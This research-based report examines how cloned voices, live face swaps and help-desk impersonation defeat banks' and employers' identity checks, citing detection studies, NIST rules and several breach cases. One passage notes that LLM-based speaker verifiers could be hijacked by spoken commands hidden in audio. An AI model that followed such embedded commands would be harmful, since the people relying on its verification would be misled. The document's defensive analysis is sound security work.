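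Cox tested one voice at one bank, with a recording he had made for the purpose, so his success shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The test is also more than three years old. Cloning has improved since then, and Lloyds may have changed its checks.

### How often clones pass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often cloned voices passed a speaker verifier. They trained three openly available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. They set the verifier's threshold so that it would wrongly accept a stranger's natural voice 0.01% of the time, which is NIST's limit for biometrics.

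| Cloning method | Clones accepted as the real speaker | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech, first system | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Text-to-speech, second system | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

A verifier that met NIST's limit for ordinary strangers thus accepted between 43% and 83% of clones.

Raising the threshold would help only a little. Most clones that averaged 0.598 passed and most that averaged 0.558 failed, so the threshold was probably between those values. Genuine recordings typically score about 0.6 or higher, so a bank that raised the threshold much further would reject its own customers.

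An impostor may also get several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of three would work about 82% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a clone that fails once is likely to fail again.

Hong and colleagues describe the systems they attacked as commercial, but they trained the verifier in the experiment themselves on a public collection of recordings. A bank's product might do better, particularly if it also checks for signs of synthesis. The 20 minutes of speech per person is also more than an impostor would have for many private customers, though not for a chief executive who gives interviews.

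Newer speaker verification systems that use large language models may have a further weakness. They take in speech together with written instructions and answer in words whether two voices match. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide spoken commands in the audio to redirect the model's reasoning, which they consider a new kind of threat that researchers have barely begun to study.

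### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank can add an *anti-spoofing* system, software that estimates whether a machine produced a voice, regardless of whose voice it is. Hong and colleagues trained several on their clones. The best had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speakers absent from its training data, as long as the clones came from the same three cloning systems used in training.

The detector's error rate rose to 24.84%, about 30 times as high, on speech from eight other generators. Random guessing would give 50%. The test used only 326 clips, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 30%. Many of the generators were closed products or existed only as demonstrations, for which developers tend to choose their best samples. Even so, a detector with a real error rate near 1% would almost never do this badly.

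Noise also made the detector much less accurate. When the speech was only ten times as powerful as the background noise, the error rate was 16.24%, but retraining the detector with artificially distorted recordings cut it to 2.55%. Engineers can prepare for noise because they know roughly what it will sound like, but they can't collect training samples from a generator that doesn't exist yet.

#### The ASVspoof 5 competition

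ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, began in 2015. Earlier rounds used studio recordings of about 100 people. The fifth used audiobook recordings that almost 2,000 volunteers had made with their own equipment. Its detection test contained 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes from 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data. Seven of the attacks included alterations designed to mislead the detector, the speaker verifier or both.

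Wang and colleagues report that two detectors that had done well in earlier rounds of the competition now had error rates of 29% and 36%. The best team restricted to the competition's own training data had an error rate of 8.61%. Teams that could also use models trained on large outside collections of speech did better, with the best at 2.59%.

Pairing speaker verification with a detector greatly reduced errors. The organisers scored these combinations on a weighted measure of errors, where a system that accepts every caller scores 1. Their own verifier scored 0.69 without a detector, and the best entry, which used several detectors, scored 0.08.

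These results are much better than the 24.84% for unseen generators, even though every attack in the competition was also unseen. The recordings may explain part of the difference. All the competition's speech came from audiobooks, so the genuine clips in the test, at least, were similar to those used to train the detectors.

A follow-up test supports this explanation. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, a longer paper with the same short title, ran four of the top five open-data systems on other collections, with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips from each:

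| Test collection | Equal error rates of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (two sets) | 10.6% to 25.6% |
| Clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from the internet | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Detectors that handled the new fakes made roughly three times as many errors on fakes from 2015, so newer fakes are not always harder to detect. The detectors had apparently learned the peculiarities of one collection, including how its genuine speech was recorded. Difficulty also depended on training data within the competition, where an old method that joins fragments of recorded speech was the hardest attack for teams with restricted training data but among the easiest for teams with outside data.

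Compression also made clones harder to detect, and narrowband telephone formats did so more than wideband ones. *Neural codecs*, which compress speech and rebuild it with a neural network, made detection harder still, because they can leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those in a clone. If phone services adopt these codecs widely, detectors will probably mistake more genuine callers for clones.

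#### Setting the threshold before the call

An equal error rate overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because researchers find the threshold after they know which clips are fake, while a bank has to choose one in advance. The organisers also set a threshold in advance, at about −0.64, by assuming that 5% of clips would be fake and that accepting a fake would be ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip.

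The detector with the 2.59% error rate produced scores between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of −0.64 it would have accepted every fake. Its scores separated fakes from genuine clips very well but were on the wrong scale. Wang and colleagues show that a simple conversion fixes most of the problem. A bank that bought such a detector and trusted the advertised error rate might not realize that the scores needed converting.

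### What human listeners can hear

An employee or parent who takes a call usually has no tool for detecting cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested 604 listeners with clones of 220 American speakers. The clones were made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, the company whose service Cox had used.

In the first experiment, 304 people heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person spoke in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. The table gives the median listener's answers.

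| The two clips | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |

On average, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the voice it imitated about 80% of the time. They could usually tell two similar people apart, so they weren't just answering "same" to everything.

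The second experiment asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. So people miss about four in ten clones even when they know a clip may be fake and are focused only on judging it.

People on a real call might be better or worse at detecting a cloned voice than these listeners were. The listeners were judging strangers, and a mother might notice something wrong with her daughter's voice that they would miss. The clips also averaged only about five seconds, and longer ones were easier to judge. But the listeners heard clear audio instead of a phone line, and nobody was telling them about an accident or an urgent payment.

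In a follow-up with 30 people, listeners were also more accurate with unscripted speech, with a median accuracy of 76.7% for spontaneous answers and 56.7% for scripted speech, though there were too few data to separate this from the effect of length. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions.

That advice is sensible but may work less well against live voice conversion. The clones in the experiment were made from transcripts, which can lose the hesitations of natural speech, while in voice conversion a human operator supplies them. Open-ended questions probably help more because the impostor may not know the answers, and an agreed code word also relies on the impostor not knowing it.

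Background noise is a poor clue. Listeners mentioned it 79 times when they explained their choices, but the average noise level had no significant effect on their performance.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners consistently tended to call clones human and, in some conditions, could not tell AI voices from real ones at all. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. The researchers hope that more specialised training could make use of this change in brain responses. Until a study shows that it does, a bank has little reason to rely on staff to recognise clones by ear.

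### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when impostors are rare. Suppose a bank receives 75,000 calls, 100 of them from impostors using cloned voices, and its detector catches 95% of the clones but wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers. The detector would flag 95 cloned calls and 749 genuine ones.

- The detector flags 95 of the 100 impostors and misses five.
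- It also flags 1% of the 74,900 genuine callers, which is 749 people.
- The bank therefore gets 844 alarms, of which 95 are right, or about 11%.

Roughly eight out of nine flagged callers are genuine customers. The detector is still useful, because a flagged caller is about 84 times as likely to be an impostor as the average caller. But a bank that blocked every flagged caller would shut out 749 customers to stop 95 impostors.

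In the example, one call in 750 comes from an impostor. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, report that banks flagged about that proportion of calls as potentially fraudulent. Some flagged calls may be legitimate, and some fraudulent callers may not use a clone, so the true share of cloned voices may be far lower. With only ten impostors, the same detector would raise about 759 alarms, of which only nine or ten would be correct.

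The measured error rates can go through the same calculation, on the generous assumption that they would hold on a bank's phone lines:

| Who or what judges the 75,000 calls | Impostors flagged | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' detector, familiar generators | 99 | 622 | 13.7% |
| The same detector, unfamiliar generators | 75 | 18,605 | 0.4% |
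| An average listener in Barrington and colleagues' study | 61 | 24,417 | 0.2% |

If each alarm took three minutes to check, checking them all would take about 36 hours with familiar generators and 934 hours with unfamiliar ones.

The bank can improve these odds without a better detector by acting on alarms only for the kinds of calls where impostors are most common. Suppose that 3,000 of the calls ask to change a phone number or add a payee, and that 80 of the 100 impostors are among them. The detector in the first example would flag 76 of those impostors and about 29 genuine callers, so 72% of the alarms would be correct. The other 20 impostors would go unexamined, but their requests would be less dangerous.

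A synthetic-speech detector also can't identify an impostor who uses a natural voice. It would also flag a genuine customer who has lost her speech and talks through a synthesiser, so the bank needs another way to check her.

*Watermarks*, inaudible marks that a voice service adds to its output, would give a more reliable signal when they are present. Goldstein and Sattar suggest that a missing watermark could also be worth investigating, but that seems mistaken because natural speech has no watermark either. Barrington and colleagues point out that scammers would move to services that don't add watermarks.

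### NIST's ban and the case for voice as one signal

NIST's current guidelines permit fingerprints and faces alongside a physical authenticator but prohibit biometric comparison based on voice, which "SHALL NOT be used". The capitals mark a binding requirement, but it does not apply to banks.

Suppliers argue that a bank should combine voice with other evidence. Brett Beranek of Nuance, which sells voice biometrics, told Biometric Update that software can estimate the risk of each conversation from the voice, the caller's surroundings and technical details of the call. Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection, also describe voice analysis as one layer among several. They acknowledge that many detectors lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls and advise banks to measure false alarms under their own conditions.

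The strength of a voice match as evidence depends on the type of impostor. If Nadia's real voice matches 95% of the time and the other rates are those from Hong and colleagues' experiment, a match is 9,500 times as likely from Nadia as from a stranger speaking naturally. But it is only 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely from Nadia as from someone playing a clone of her voice, which is almost no evidence. A mismatch gives the bank stronger evidence, since it is 3.5 to 11 times as likely from a clone as from Nadia.

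A bank could therefore reasonably treat a voice mismatch as a reason to ask for more proof and give a match very little weight. This is consistent with the reasoning behind NIST's ban, because the caller still has to prove control of an authenticator. It would also catch impostors who don't clone the customer's voice, and there are presumably still many of them.

Banks adopted voice recognition largely to speed up telephone logins. It saves time only if a match lets the caller skip other checks, which is when a cloned voice does the most damage. Customers also cannot change their voice after someone has cloned it, as they could change a password.

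A correct voice match can also mislead a bank. Goldstein and Sattar describe fraudsters who coach victims during a call, telling them what to say. Speaker verification accepts the caller because she is the real customer. Researchers are studying whether changes in how intensely she speaks or how she responds could reveal the coaching, but that work is at an early stage.

After Cox's test, Biometric Update reported that multiple US and European banks used voice authentication for telephone logins. It is unclear which banks still accept it, and whether they now treat a match as proof of identity or only as one signal among others. Customers who have enrolled their voices can ask their bank about both, and whether they can turn the feature off.

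## Live face swaps against video calls and face checks

A *live face swap* replaces the face of the person on camera with someone else's in real time, and the new face copies the person's movements and expressions. How much this helps an impostor depends on whether the face is used to unlock a phone, to match a selfie to an identity document for a bank, or to recognise a colleague on a video call.

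| Use of the face | Who or what compares it | Who controls the camera | What a live swap offers an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | The phone, using a stored scan of its owner | Whoever holds the phone, but the camera is built in | Very little |
| Matching a selfie to a document | The bank's software or staff | The applicant | A face that matches a stolen document |
| Recognising a colleague on a call | The other person's memory | The caller | A familiar face that can hold a conversation |

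A phone that checks its owner's face uses its own camera, so even an impostor with an excellent copy of the face would have to steal the phone and show the copy to that camera. A live face swap is hardly better for this than a good video or mask. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device partly because a central system exposes many people to the same attack.

A bank that opens accounts online is in a weaker position because it receives whatever the applicant's device sends. Suppose an impostor has stolen Nadia's driving licence and applies in her name from a laptop. The bank asks for a picture of the licence and a short video of the applicant, and the impostor sends a video with Nadia's face swapped onto their own. Comparing the two faces doesn't help, because a better swap produces a closer match. On a work call, there is usually no comparison with a photo, and colleagues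 simply judge whether the face looks right.

### How the swap follows a person's movements

The software repeats the same steps for every frame of video:

1. It finds the operator's face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips.
2. From these points, it works out the angle of the head and the expression.
3. A neural network generates the target's face at that angle and with that expression.
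4. The software blends the new face into the frame and leaves the operator's hair, neck and surroundings.

To keep up with video at 30 frames a second, face-swap software has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Some tools need a model trained on one particular target. Others can work from a single public photo and run on a consumer graphics card, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). The swapped face can flicker, show a seam around the edge, look less like the target at extreme angles or break up when something passes in front of it. The swap doesn't change the operator's voice, so imitating someone the victim knows well usually takes a voice clone too.

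Unlike a recording, a live face swap can react in real time by nodding, laughing or following instructions, because a real person is operating it. The fake colleagues in the 2024 Arup fraud were pre-recorded, according to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026).

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, an impostor holds a photo, a mask or a screen up to a real camera. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds fake footage to the checking software in place of the camera's picture. A common way to do this is with a *virtual camera*, a program that other software treats as an ordinary webcam.

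A liveness check tests whether a face comes from a living person who is present at the time. Many detect physical traces of a fake, such as glare from a screen, the texture of printed paper or a face with no depth. Injected footage has none of these traces because nothing was held up to a camera. A live swap also copies the operator's natural blinking and movement. A check that reliably catches masks and screens can therefore pass an injected swap.

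Testing standards have had the same gap. According to *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, the international framework lists nine points where someone could attack a biometric system. The established standards for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107, cover only one of the nine, the point where a face or finger is presented to the sensor.

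Injection is also easier to repeat. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say presentation attacks are mostly manual and small in scale, while an attacker who has found a way to inject footage can reuse the method.

### What NIST's two error rates measure

Besides its limit of 1 in 10,000 on false matches, NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks on biometric sign-in get the impostor accepted as the person being impersonated. NIST calls this share the *impostor attack presentation accept rate*. Temoshok and colleagues make the 7% limit binding when a service checks an applicant's identity remotely.

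A 7% limit is fairly loose. Under NIST's rules, a system that meets it can allow ten failed attempts in a row before imposing delays. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an impostor would have about a 52% chance of succeeding within ten tries. The real chance is probably lower, as with repeated attempts by a voice clone.

Neither number measures resistance to injection, so a system could score zero on both and still accept every injected face swap. The false match rate excludes deliberate imitation of any kind. Testers get the presentation figure by putting fakes in front of a working camera, which injected video bypasses.

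### Liveness checks and genuine cameras

A *passive* liveness check analyses ordinary footage, while an *active* check asks the user to do something, such as turn their head. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 12 passive and six active systems against presentation attacks. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for catching attacks, as did three of the six active ones, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

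The best passive system nevertheless missed only 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system that met all the minimum standards missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. The label "active" or "passive" is therefore a poor guide, so a bank choosing a product should look at that product's results.

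These results don't show how the systems would handle injected footage. The department has since extended its testing to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

Checking only that the user turned their head does little to rule out a live swap, because the swapped face turns with the operator's head. Firc and colleagues cite researchers who had defeated motion checks in commercial services and mobile apps. A motion check is more useful if the movement disrupts the swap and the software examines the picture for the resulting flaws.

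A service can also check where the footage came from. Its app can look for a virtual camera, software imitating a phone, or a phone whose built-in protections have been removed. The device or camera can also use a cryptographic key to show that it is genuine, similar to the attestation that some passkey devices provide. Experts quoted by Biometric Update consider attestation by the camera's own software technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras lack such protection.

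A camera verified as genuine can still film a fake shown on a screen. But that is a presentation attack, which ordinary liveness checks are much better at catching, so camera verification and liveness checks work best together.

### Tests of challenges during a call

Firc and colleagues tested random challenges against live face swaps in 108 sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two publicly available swap tools, which the researchers treat as current, in the other 72. One tool ran models trained on particular targets, and the other worked from four photos of each target. The researchers injected the swaps through a virtual camera and matched each volunteer with targets of the same gender and ethnic group, which makes a swap more convincing.

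In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few genuine sessions, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. As with alarms about cloned voices, most of the people such a system rejects would be genuine.

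The researchers also tested how well a detector that had not been trained on either swap tool separated swaps from real faces before and during the challenges. They used the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores from all the actions. This means the detector ranked about 12% of attack-genuine pairs in the wrong order before the challenges and about 1% during them.

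Some of that improvement may have come from having more footage. The challenges supplied at least five stretches of video to average, compared with a single two-second stretch of holding still. A test in which people simply sat still for longer would show how much the actions themselves contributed. Results for individual types of action suggest that their effect was modest:

| What the person did | AUC against the tool with trained models | AUC against the tool using photos |
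|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two demands | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering part of the face made swaps by the photo-based tool harder to detect than when the person held still. Of eight comparisons with holding still, this was the only one where the difference stood out from statistical noise, and one in eight could do so by chance. The tool had a feature switched on that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face. This probably explains the result, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the feature off.

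An earlier test, GOTCHA, used recordings of 47 people, many more than the 2026 test, but its face-swap software dated from about 2022. Its challenges visibly degraded the fakes. A service that chose its challenges from those results might now rely on covering the face, which was the least effective challenge against one of the newer tools. Services need to repeat these tests as the tools change.

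People also took longer to complete actions when using a face swap. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 seconds with the tool that used trained models and 3.6 seconds with the photo-based one. Average response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. The timing difference was clearest when people covered their faces, an action that gave the detector less evidence against the photo-based tool. But the researchers discarded sessions that timed out, and part of the delay came from the computer creating the swap. A faster computer would reduce that delay, and a genuine customer on a slow connection might be mistaken for an attacker.

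*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) also uses delay to detect fakes. In its proposed check, the user's eyes must follow random changes of light and position on the screen. A recording would show responses to an old pattern, and a live swap would respond late. The penalty for lateness rises with the square of the delay, so an attacker who halved the extra delay would cut the penalty to about a quarter.

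### Rules and tests for remote identity checks

NIST's rules for remote identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4, deal with injection directly. Temoshok and colleagues write there that comparing faces doesn't prevent injection or forged media, and that liveness checks help but aren't sufficient. They therefore require further controls:

- The service must use technical controls that make it more likely that footage comes from a real sensor, for instance by detecting virtual cameras.
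- It must analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery. It must also test its software on both genuine and forged examples, and record how many forgeries the software misses.
- If a member of staff conducts the check by video, they must have training in signs such as long delays, mismatched sound or uneven skin tone.
- Staff must also introduce random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face.

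Device attestation and human review of the software's decisions are only recommended. Unlike the rules for presentation attacks, the rules for injected fakes set no maximum share that a service may accept. A service could comply while using a weak detector, as long as it documented the results.

An impostor with a forged licence may not need a face swap. If the licence carries Nadia's name and the impostor's photo, the impostor's own face will match it. The same rules let document-checking software accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents.

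European rules go further in requiring injection tests. An annex published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets ETSI TS 119 461 as the reference standard for checking the identity of people who receive certain legally recognised digital certificates. That standard refers to CEN's specification for injection attacks. Companies that enrol people for the EU's digital identity wallets need a "High" level certification in detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*.

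According to the same article, the companies that issue these certificates must align with the revised EU identity law by 21 May 2026. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that they have until the end of 2026 for the biometric tests, which cover face matching and both kinds of attack.

CEN's specification grades attacks by difficulty. A testing laboratory explains in *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article in Biometric Update, that each attack gets a weight based on factors such as the time and expertise it requires. The "Substantial" level includes virtual cameras, while "High" adds deeper tampering with a phone's software. As better tools make an attack easier, its weight falls and it can move to a lower level. A certificate is therefore good evidence only about the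 attacks the laboratory tried at the time.

Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* reports that government agencies have criticised the specification for lacking the technical detail needed to validate products. The agencies consider reading the electronic chip in an identity document safer, though some countries restrict this by law. The planned international standard, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft, and the testing laboratory expects it to be published in 2027.

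### How well people and software recognise fake video

People detect deepfakes only slightly better than chance. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools many experiments) in which people were about 55.5% accurate overall. An employee who is equally accurate with real and fake faces would judge 55.5% of real colleagues to be genuine, but also 44.5% of fakes. A real colleague is therefore only about 1.25 times as likely as an impostor to seem genuine, so the employee's impression is almost no evidence that the caller is real.

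That average comes from experiments with older generators, so people are unlikely to do better against the best current ones. The experiments also didn't test live work calls, where an employee who knows a colleague well might notice an odd mannerism, but might also be less careful because the meeting seems routine.

Software does better under controlled conditions, with the AUC of 0.878 for people holding still, but its performance depends on the generator that made the fake. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which detectors trained on older fakes did worse on images from diffusion models, newer generators that build an image by gradually removing noise. Detectors of cloned voices have the same problem.

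In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) propose estimating where on the screen a caller is looking and using what the call displays there, a clue that single images lack, to help detect a fake. Genuine callers also look away, for example at notes or a second monitor, so a bank would need to measure false alarms in ordinary meetings before relying on this method.

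An employee without such software can still ask a caller to turn their head, and should end the call if the face visibly breaks up. But the 2026 challenge test measured a detector's scores, not what a person would notice. A face that looks normal throughout doesn't confirm who is on the call.

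## Account recovery and help desks

A help-desk agent usually has less evidence of who someone is than a colleague on a video call does. The agent has probably never met the caller, so has no memory of their face or voice to compare, and the caller often claims to have lost the phone they would use to prove their identity. But the agent, unlike the colleague, can replace the authenticators on the account.

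Suppose Nadia's bank accepts only her passkey at sign-in, but its call centre will enrol a new phone for anyone who knows her date of birth and her last two payments. An impostor who knows those details can take over her account by calling the bank, without attacking the passkey. The American Hospital Association similarly warned hospitals that if a help desk enrols an impostor's phone, even "phishing-resistant" authentication no longer protects the employee's account.

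An impostor who fails can call again and reach a different agent, and each extra attempt raises the chance that one will succeed, as with repeated approval requests. NIST limits wrong guesses at a code, but a call centre that keeps no record of refused requests sets no limit on repeat calls. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) reports that criminals who phone employees sometimes return to the same organisation weeks after a failed attempt, so call centres should keep these records for months.

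### From the call to the new device

*Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes how impostors obtained resets by posing as hospital employees in financial roles.

| Stage | What the agent hears or sees | What it is worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The call arrives | A number with a local area code | Almost nothing, since an outsider can get a local number |
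| The caller gives a name and job | A real employee's details | Little, since professional networking sites often list both |
| The agent asks security questions | The right staff number and last four digits of the Social Security number | Little, if an earlier data breach exposed them |
| The caller explains the problem | A broken phone that can't receive codes | Nothing, since the agent can't check it |
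| The agent enrols a new phone | A phone that now works with the account | Nothing, since it shows only that the caller has the new phone |

The impostor gains lasting control at the final stage, when they enroll a phone as the second factor. With only a new password, they would still lack that factor, and the employee would notice when the old password stopped working. The phone stays enrolled even if the password is changed again.

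In HC3's cases, the impostors used this access to change payment details on insurers' websites. They also wrote to payment processors from employees' email accounts. The diverted money went to US bank accounts the impostors controlled and then overseas.

More questions of the same kind wouldn't help much, because one leak can supply all the answers. After a breach, an employee can change a password but not the last digits of a Social Security number.

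### Clorox, Co-op and Marks & Spencer

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, paid the IT company Cognizant to run its service desk. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes Clorox's lawsuit over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that a criminal called the desk several times on 11 August, and that agents gave out new passwords without checking the caller's identity and changed the phone number that received texted codes. The Record, citing court documents, reports that agents also allegedly reset the caller's Microsoft multi-factor authentication twice that day. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million, including more than $49 million to repair the damage.

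Cognizant rejects the blame, saying that Clorox hired it "for a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it performed them reasonably (Insurance Journal, 2025). A California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March but let most of the lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The court treated the handling of passwords and second factors as a critical security function, according to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Hunton. But the court was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead, so the ruling didn't establish what happened on the calls.

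Clorox says agents should have sent the caller to a self-service tool. If the tool wasn't available, they were supposed to ask for the manager's name and the caller's user name, then email both the employee and the manager after the reset. An impostor could probably have found both names. The emails might have been more useful, because the real employee or the manager could have reported the reset before the next call.

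In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK economic security* (2025), Rob Elsey, chief digital information officer of the British retailer Co-op, told MPs that an attacker had impersonated a colleague, answered several security questions correctly and got the colleague's account reset. The attacker began to misuse the account about an hour later, on 25 April 2025. Co-op's systems raised the alarm within minutes, but the attackers still copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. Restoring service took around 14 days. Dates of birth are common answers to security questions, so one successful reset can help an impostor obtain others.

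Attackers had entered the systems of Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they used "sophisticated impersonation", posed as a specific person using that person's details, and got in partly through a third party. That would fit a help-desk reset, but Norman didn't say there was one. M&S discovered the intrusion on 19 April and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Much of the disruption came from M&S shutting down its own systems to contain the attack, so the figure doesn't measure the harm from the impersonation alone.

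None of the three companies mentions AI in its account. Clorox says a caller with an ordinary human voice simply asked for a password, and at Co-op answering questions correctly was enough. A voice clone would have helped little if the agents didn't know what the real employees sounded like.

### Warnings about resets in 2026

Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about attacks, has warned of a repeatable sequence in *Shiny Hunters Impact to Health Sector and Recommended Mitigation Strategies*. A phone call leads to a help-desk reset or a newly enrolled device, then to control of an employee's single sign-on account, and finally to the theft of data from connected services. SC Media's *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts* (29 July 2026) lists Medtronic and DentaQuest among the companies recently affected, but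 doesn't report whether a help desk let the attackers in.

*Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector* (Jones, 2026) reports that by late September, social-engineering attacks had hit more than a dozen Health-ISAC members in about two months. That figure includes help-desk resets as well as calls that trick employees into revealing their own logins.

Health-ISAC recommends a "no same-call" rule, which bars agents from completing a reset during the call in which it is requested. Before resetting anything, the agent opens a ticket and calls a known number. This removes the pressure of a live conversation, but a genuine employee who has lost a phone can't answer a call to it. HC3 warns that an impostor may claim to be too busy for a call-back, so agents need permission to leave a request unresolved.

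Help-desk agents find it harder to refuse a reset when the caller says a patient is waiting. Paubox reports that a Health-ISAC white paper of 17 August describes people who pose as clinicians and cite urgent patient care to get a reset. A hospital could let a colleague who is already signed in look up the patient's record, so that the agent can refuse the reset without delaying treatment.

Neither HC3's alert nor Health-ISAC's recommendations document a case in which an attacker used a cloned voice or live face swap to obtain a reset. HC3 mentions AI voices only as something attackers may try.

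### NIST's four recovery methods

Temoshok and colleagues recognise four general ways to recover an account:

| Method | How it works | How an impostor could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | At enrolment, the user gets a long random code to keep offline, and it works once | Find the code or persuade the user to reveal it |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends at least six random digits to an address it has already validated | Take over the phone number or mailbox, or pose as the service and ask for the code |
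| Recovery contact | A trusted friend or relative receives a code and passes it to the user | Ring the contact with a clone of the user's voice |
| Repeated identity proofing | The user repeats some or all of the original identity check | Use stolen or forged documents and, in a remote check, a live face swap |

NIST's list of account recovery methods doesn't include a conversation with a help-desk agent, but NIST allows a service to use one as an additional method if the service analyses the risk and documents its decision.

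Imitating the account holder's voice doesn't help an impostor get past a check for a saved recovery code, because software does the checking. The code has at least 64 random bits, which rules out guessing. An issued recovery code, which the service sends to the user, is easier to intercept and can last much longer than a sign-in code. NIST allows ten minutes for a code sent by text or phone call, 24 hours for one sent by email and 21 days for one sent by letter within the contiguous United States.

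A voice clone is most useful against a recovery contact. If Nadia has named her brother as hers, he expects her to ask for the code and may have only her voice to identify her by. The service may give him an extra 24 hours to pass the code on, so he has time to check with her another way.

Repeating identity proofing is more secure if the service kept a picture of Nadia's face from the original check. An impostor who forges a licence with their own photo would then also need a face swap to pass.

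#### Recovering an account with two factors

For an account that uses two factors, one recovery code isn't enough. Temoshok and colleagues require one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
- one recovery code and a single-factor authenticator that still works
- repeated identity proofing.

A texted code and an emailed code don't satisfy the requirement for two codes, because both are issued codes. But a password counts as a single-factor authenticator. If Nadia's account still has a password, an impostor who knows it and has taken over her phone number can use it with a texted code to recover the account, even if she always signs in with a passkey.

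The same minimum applies to accounts that can reach AAL3, NIST's highest level of authentication, except when the account holder proved their identity in an attended, on-site check at NIST's highest proofing level. In that case, the service must compare the person's biometric with the one it collected at the check. A bank that wants recovery to be as strong as its passkeys therefore has to require more than NIST's minimum.

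### What stricter recovery costs a genuine user

Suppose Nadia loses her phone on a Friday evening and can't sign in to her work account. Her employer could ask for any of these:

| Remedy | What an impostor would have to do | What it costs Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from a device she has already enrolled | Steal and unlock the device, or persuade her to approve | A few minutes, but she can't use this route without a second device |
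| A manager's confirmation | Deceive the manager too, or take over the manager's account | A wait until the manager replies, perhaps on Monday |
| A waiting period with notices to all known contacts | Avoid discovery until it ends | No access for the whole period |
| An in-person visit | Appear with convincing documents and risk arrest | Travel and time, which may be impractical if she works remotely or has a disability |

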